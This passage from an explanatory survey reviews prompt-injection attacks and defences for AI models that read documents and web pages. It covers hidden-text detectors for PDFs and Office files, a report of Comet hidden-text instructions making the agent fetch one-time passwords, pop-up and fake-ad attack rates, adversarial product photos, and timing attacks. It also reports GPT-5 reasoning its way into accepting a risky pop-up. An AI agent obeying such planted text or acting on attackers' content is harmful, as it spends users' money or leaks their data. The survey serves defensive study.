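| CrackedPDFs detector | Caught 971 of 973 altered PDFs | 78 of 1,946 harmless PDFs (4%) | Not reported |
| Liu and Ming's scanner | Flagged its test file for each of the 25 gaps | Font warnings on 6.8% of academic papers | Under 0.3 seconds |
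| Prism | Corrected all 5 attacks and 28 further files | 5 of 193 files (2.6%) | 0.5 milliseconds, or about 12 seconds with rendering |
| Reading page images | 0 of 25 gaps exposed in Gemini 3's web chat | Not measured | Over 20 seconds with ordinary text recognition |

These differences matter at the scale of a large conference. The 497 papers that ICML rejected were about 2% of its submissions, so it received roughly 25,000. At the rates in the table, PhantomLint would raise about 23 false alarms on that many papers and take 20 days on one laptop. Liu and Ming's scanner would take about two hours but give about 1,700 font warnings.

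PhantomLint works through a document one block of text at a time:

1. Extract the text and compare it with a list of ten typical phrases, such as requests for a positive review.
2. If part of the block resembles one of them, draw that region of the page as an image.
3. Read the image with OCR.
4. Report any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the image.

The method doesn't depend on how someone hid the text, and it worked on all nine hiding techniques Murray tried. But its perfect score on real files is weaker evidence than it appears, because Murray found many of those files by searching the web for typical phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list.

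Murray chose the papers ICML accepted in 2025 because the conference's organisers had found a handful of hidden instructions in them. PhantomLint flagged three of the papers, all by mistake, and found none of the known cases. Either the papers' authors removed the instructions from the final versions, or the tool missed them.

PhantomLint can't detect a false fact that doesn't resemble an instruction, such as a wrong budget total. It also can't detect a footer missing from the extracted text, because it only checks for extracted words that are absent from the image.

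CrackedPDFs contains 29,322 computer-generated PDFs. The benchmark pairs each altered file with a harmless one from the same base document, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising traces of the generation process. The researchers' detector combines extracted text with information about the PDF's structure, such as where text is and whether it is visible. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the altered files.

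That comparison suggests developers should check a PDF before extraction discards its layout. However, detectors that used only structure also did poorly. A simple model that used only words got a perfect score, but it relied partly on markers that the generator left in the text. The main detector's training excluded those markers.

The detector's average false-alarm rate combines very different rates for two groups of harmless files. Its reported accuracy on matched pairs implies that almost all of the 78 false alarms were among the 973 matched files, a rate of about 8%. It also had trouble with some hiding methods absent from its training. For messages hidden as acrostics, it scored the altered file as more suspicious than its harmless partner only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark has no PDFs from everyday use and no attackers who adapt to the detector.

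Prism can handle false facts as well as hidden instructions. It uses the Office file format's rules to work out whether text is visible, which footers belong on the page and how a number should appear, so it gives the model $1,000 instead of 1,000,000. These rules don't determine every layout. In one of Li's examples, a floating text box adds "not" to "the contract is valid", but the box's position depends on the program displaying the file. In such cases, Prism renders the page in two programs, has a vision model read both images and reports any disagreement.

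Almost every presentation and about a fifth of Word documents need this slower step. The fast part of Prism doesn't yet cover most PowerPoint text or the text in Excel charts. It also let through text in a font too small to read. Li wrote the 28 additional test files as variations on the original attacks, so they provide little evidence about attacks that work in other ways.

Li found evidence in favour of reading page images when testing Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models. With two of the models, Notion used only extracted text, and all five attacks succeeded every time. With a third, Grok 4.6, it also examined the displayed document, and every attack failed.

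This protection lasts only as long as the service keeps reading images. Liu and Ming added harmless pages to their test PDFs and put the attack on the last page. Gemini 3's web chat exposed no gaps at 40 or 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages. It had apparently switched to text extraction, perhaps to save money, without telling the user. Reading page images also doesn't protect against instructions or false claims that are visible on the page.

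### Text meant for other readers

Documents can contain hidden text for good reasons. Blind people may rely on software that reads aloud image descriptions that aren't shown on the page, and the separate text layer in a PDF lets people search and copy its contents. Deleting all hidden text would remove useful information along with the attacks.

Image descriptions aren't part of the default display, so Li counts them as invisible. Prism leaves out invisible text, so a model that depends on Prism may not receive the description of a chart. Speaker notes raise a similar problem, since an audience doesn't see them but a user may want the model to summarise them.

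Scanners can also flag ordinary files. Liu and Ming checked 30 of their scanner's font warnings by hand and found that all were harmless. Most came from academic papers written in TeX, a typesetting system whose fonts often lack the information extractors need. They recommend comparing the two views after such a warning, rather than blocking the file on the warning alone.

Hidden text that agrees with the page doesn't violate soundness. A searchable scan, for example, usually has an invisible layer of recognised words over the picture of the page, and OCR can check those words against the picture. An image description is harder to check, because software has to understand a chart to decide whether its description adds a false claim. Liu and Ming therefore don't require displayed and extracted text to be identical, and leave each service to decide which differences are legitimate.

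## Web pages read by AI agents

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser for a user. It looks at a page, picks an action such as clicking a button, looks at the result and repeats this until it finishes the task. An agent that misreads a page can spend the user's money before anyone checks, whereas a chat assistant that misreads a document gives a wrong answer, which its user may notice.

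### How an agent reads a page

Suppose an online shop lists a kettle with this markup:

```html
<img src="k1.jpg" alt="Steel kettle, two litres">
<p>$35</p>
<p style="display: none">Price before sale: $42</p>
<button aria-label="Buy steel kettle">Buy</button>
```

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by the version of the page they mainly use. The computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google rely on screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source agent, reads the tree of elements. The browsing agent in Microsoft's AutoGen uses the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. Many agents combine these sources.

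| Part of the page | Screenshot | Element tree | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | The picture | File name and description | Description |
| Price | $35 | $35 | $35 |
| Hidden price | Nothing | $42 | Nothing |
| Button | "Buy" | "Buy" and the longer label | "Buy steel kettle" |

The screenshot is closest to what a shopper sees, although it can contain pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The accessibility tree leaves out the hidden price but includes the photo's description and the button's longer label. Sighted shoppers normally don't see this text, and whoever writes the markup can set it to anything.

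Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a company that makes a browser agent, explains in *Building Browser Agents* why developers combine sources of information about a page. One form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree. However, the tree may not show which element covers another, so an agent can click a button behind an open dialog box. Screenshots show this, but models often miss small targets, such as the dates in a pop-up calendar. Some agents therefore draw numbered boxes on the screenshot and let the model choose a target by number.

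### Prompt injection

The user's request and the page's text both enter the model's context, and the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Hidden requests for favourable reviews in academic papers worked this way, but an agent can also take actions based on the text it reads.

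Vardanyan describes an attack that security researchers at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated on Perplexity's AI browser Comet. They hid instructions in a web page, using white text on a white background and HTML comments. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, it carried out actions on other sites, such as fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but Comet could reach that data because it acted with the user's logins.

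### Three levels of control over a shopping page

A customer who writes a review, like a spammer, has no original text to stay close to. What limits the customer is the part of the page they can write in. Let p be the page and R the region that the attacker controls. The attacker can then produce

C_R(p) = every page that matches p outside R.

The attacker can put anything in R that the site will accept. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for at most $40, and the shop's page shows four kettles, some reviews and an advertisement.

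| Attacker | What they control | What they might do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The words of one review | Address an instruction to the agent, or make a false claim about a kettle | Change a price or add a button |
| Advertiser | The banner's picture and link, and sometimes its markup | Draw a fake cookie notice that opens another site | Edit the listings or reviews |
| Shop owner | The whole site, including its scripts and timing | Raise the price after the agent has decided to buy | Edit the user's request or the agent's built-in instructions |

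An agent that withstands everything a shop's owner can do also withstands customers and advertisers, but one that withstands customers and advertisers may not withstand the owner. The three also call for different protection. A dishonest owner can cheat human shoppers too, so using an agent mainly adds risk to things outside the shop, such as the user's email. When a customer writes a hostile review, the owner is on the user's side and can help by marking which text came from customers.

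### Whole sites under the attacker's control

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 330 tasks across six simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The user was malicious in two of the six kinds of attack. In the other four, the user was honest and the attacker controlled the site, and each of these four kinds had 30 tasks. An attack counted as successful if, according to the site's records, the attacker had fully achieved their goal. The table gives success rates for six of the models.

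| Model | Pop-up | Fake advertisement | Confusing elements | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 66.7% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.3% | 46.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GLM-4.5V | 96.7% | 43.3% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 80.0% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 20.2% |
| Aguvis | 76.7% | 3.3% | 50.0% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 80.0% and 76.7% as the last two models' rates for fake advertisements, but its results table shows that they are for pop-ups.)

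Pop-ups succeeded against every model in more than three-quarters of the tasks, far more often than injected text did. In one case that Ying and colleagues examined, GPT-5 interpreted a pop-up correctly but then generated reasoning that justified accepting the risk.

UI-TARS and Aguvis, two models trained specifically to operate interfaces, may have resisted injected text simply because they tend to ignore added instructions. Even when a malicious instruction was added to the user's own request, they followed it only 3.3% of the time. Aguvis's initial reasoning followed the injected text in 53% of tasks, though no attack reached its goal.

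These rates come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about the agents people use now. With 30 tasks per cell, each task changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points.

### One picture on a page that keeps changing

A seller in an online marketplace controls much less than the site's owner, perhaps only the photo of their own product. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) alter such a photo so that the agent clicks on that seller's listing. Their attack, WebMirage, may change each colour value by up to 16/255. This limit helps keep the photo looking normal to human shoppers, but a real seller could upload a completely different photo.

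The seller doesn't know where on the page the photo will appear or which products will be next to it. The agent's numbering changes too. If the seller's kettle is number 3 today and number 1 tomorrow, a photo that always makes the model answer "3" will sell someone else's kettle tomorrow. WebMirage therefore looks for one perturbation δ that minimises

the average over positions k and neighbouring products z of L(page(δ, k, z), label k).

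Here label k is the number the agent gives the seller's own listing when it is at position k, and L is large when the model is unlikely to choose that label. Tramèr and colleagues similarly averaged over pages to attack ad blockers, but their target was the same on every page.

Han and colleagues also found that the agent's software keeps only a short command from the model's answer, such as a click on number 3, and discards the explanation around it. When they optimised for only the words that affect the command, the target shrank from an average of 88 tokens to 9.5 and the attack's success rate rose from 70.4% to 91.9%.

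The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a simulated shop. On the public sites, the researchers swapped the photo inside their own browser and uploaded nothing. An attack counted as a success only if the browser clicked on the attacker's listing. The 91.9% success rate is an average over four agent set-ups. The best earlier attack, which aimed at a fixed number, succeeded 17.4% of the time.

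That average comes from page layouts used to optimise the attack. On new layouts, the attack succeeded 85.2% to 95.1% of the time on retail sites, depending on the model, and 60.9% to 74.9% of the time on home services sites, which often have smaller pictures. In a separate retail test, moving the photo three places and changing its neighbours reduced success to 80.0%.

The attacker needs to know the model, however. WebMirage used the full parameters of open models, most of them small. A photo made for one model worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models but only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. A seller whose customers use many different agents would gain much less than one might expect from the headline figure.

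Simple ways of cleaning up pictures didn't help much:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise of up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The researchers kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack, so accuracy starts at 100%. They also tried replacing the agent's short labels with random strings, which the attacker can't predict. On retail tasks, this cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell to 15.9%. The models could hardly use the new labels, so most of the apparent protection probably came from the agent failing at its tasks.

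### Changes between the look and the click

Even an agent that reads a page correctly can act after the page has changed. Suppose an agent sees a kettle at $35 and decides to buy it. While the model is working out its next step, the shop raises the price to $55, and the agent clicks "Buy". The page showed the true price both times and contained no instruction to the agent.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for browser agents. Let s be the state of the page when the agent looks, s′ its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

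s ≠ s′ and Bind(a, s) ≠ Bind(a, s′).

Their attacker controls a website and can schedule changes to it, but the site must keep working normally for human visitors. They tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- A pop-up or a late-loading advertisement moves into the place where the agent is about to click.
- A price, bid or stock level changes, but the button stays the same.
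- A one-time password or a puzzle for proving that the visitor is human expires before the agent can submit it.

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three resisted every change to the layout but failed all the remaining cases. Those three click on a named element instead of a point on the screen, so if the element disappears, the click usually fails instead of hitting something else. This doesn't protect them when a price changes, because the button they click is still the right one. The expiry cases are less alarming, since they mostly show that a slow agent can't log in.

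Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in ten desktop tasks. The gap between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Xu assumes an attacker who already runs a program on the user's computer, which is far more access than a shop owner has. One of Xu's attacks activates a transparent element over the page after the agent takes its screenshot. The page looks the same, but the agent's click submits the form to the attacker. The attack worked in all 45 trials with Claude. Xu's defence compares the screen just before the click with the earlier screenshot and also checks which windows are open. It caught two other kinds of attack in all 180 trials but almost never caught the transparent element.

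Jiang and colleagues' software monitors the page while the agent plans, and cancels the action if any elements or their sizes change. They protected one agent, on which attacks had succeeded in all 14 cases. With the monitor, none succeeded in ten runs of each case. Telling the model to watch for page updates made no difference. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which changes can go undetected.

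The paper doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the protected agent completes. The monitor can't distinguish an attack from an advertisement that refreshes itself, so on a busy news site the agent might keep stopping to alert the user. An attacker who only wants to block the agent could also make the page change constantly.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Some defences limit what hostile content can cause instead of trying to recognise it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) split the agent into two models. A planner receives only the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent processes the screen. A second model then reads the screen and supplies the information the program needs, such as whether there is a cookie notice or where the "Buy" button is. Its answers can select a branch of the program but can't add a step. If a review contains an instruction to open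 the user's email, the agent can't follow it unless the program already included that step.

The planner has to plan for whatever the screen might show. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

The defence reduces the number of tasks agents complete on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks without protection. With protection, it solved 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. UI-TARS, a much smaller model, lost less, partly because the protected version had a frontier model as its planner. It solved 60 of 339 tasks without protection and 51 on the first attempt with it. Counting the best of five attempts overstates how well a protected agent would do in practice, because someone has to pick the right attempt, and an agent can't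 make five purchases to find out which one was correct.

An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Many plans include a routine step that finds and dismisses a cookie notice, so an advertiser can draw a fake one inside a banner. The agent then clicks on the advertisement as part of its own plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of catching this:

- They compared the screenshot with the element tree. This worked for static Google banners, where the tree contained a frame marked as an advertisement. It failed for interactive banners, where the attacker could make the frame look like a cookie notice in the tree too.
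- They asked a second vision model to check the first one's answer. The second model struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones, and a separate attack with altered pixels got past it even at a setting that raised many false alarms.

Comparing views doesn't work if the attacker can write both, as an advertiser who supplies a banner's markup can. The checks also make the agent more expensive to run. Planning in advance used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and adding the second vision model raised that to 6.57 times.

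### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let the agent plan as it goes but track where its information came from. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and labels anything the model derives from both as untrusted. It replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, which shows the planner that, for example, a review exists but hides its words. The planner can read the text, but unless the user vouches for it first, the planner's whole context becomes untrusted and any action with consequences needs a person's approval.

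If a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest kettle under $40, the agent doesn't need the reviews, so they stay hidden from it and can't affect the purchase. If the user asks for the kettle that reviewers call quietest, the agent has to read the reviews, so the user would have to vouch for them or approve the purchase.

The researchers tested this agent, Prudentia, on WASP, a benchmark in which the attacker writes forum posts or entries in a software project's issue list. Hostile text diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tasks, depending on the site and the model, but it never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. With o3-mini on the forum, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3% because the hostile text no longer disrupted the agent.

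This result makes the method look better than it is, because the user's tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, and neither required the agent to read the hidden text. AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, is a harder test. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for an earlier agent with similar guarantees and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every action with consequences. Earlier studies found that such defences reduced task completion by up to 30% compared with unprotected agents, but Kolluri and colleagues point out that those studies let the unprotected agents act without any approval.

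The guarantee depends on correct labels. On WASP, the researchers treated posts as untrusted and the site's own buttons and menus as trusted. Those labels are appropriate when the attacker is a customer posting on an honest shop's page, but if the attacker is the shop's owner, the buttons must also be labeled untrusted (U).

### Can researchers measure progress without a bound?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that adversarial research on language models has become harder to define, solve and evaluate than work on images, where progress was already slow. They accept that the pixel norm was only a partial test of security, but it gave researchers a shared problem.

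Prompt injection has no such shared problem. An attack's success is often easy to check, for instance by seeing whether the agent sent an email, but the attacker can write almost anything almost anywhere the agent reads. Gradients are less useful for text than for pixels, and people still find stronger attacks than algorithms do, so defenders can't automatically generate the strongest attacks to train or test against. Companies also update their models without notice, and a new model may score better only because it was overfitted to a benchmark's attacks.

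Rando and colleagues discuss several replies, including that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, so the work was bound to get messier. They agree that showing a real product to be vulnerable is valuable, but they think scientific understanding needs smaller, well-defined problems. One possible example they give is limiting an attack on a language model to a fixed-length prefix.

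Another reply is that newer models are already harder to attack. The researchers accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. They also respond to the suggestion that several layers of protection might make failures rare enough, saying that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

Many other defences train models on known attacks, filter text or alter the input. Prudentia restricts what the agent may do after reading a post, so its guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes. Researchers can compare systems with this kind of guarantee by how many tasks they complete without asking for approval, but must still agree on which regions to trust and which actions have consequences. The guarantee also doesn't stop a false review from misleading an agent that the user has allowed to rely on it.
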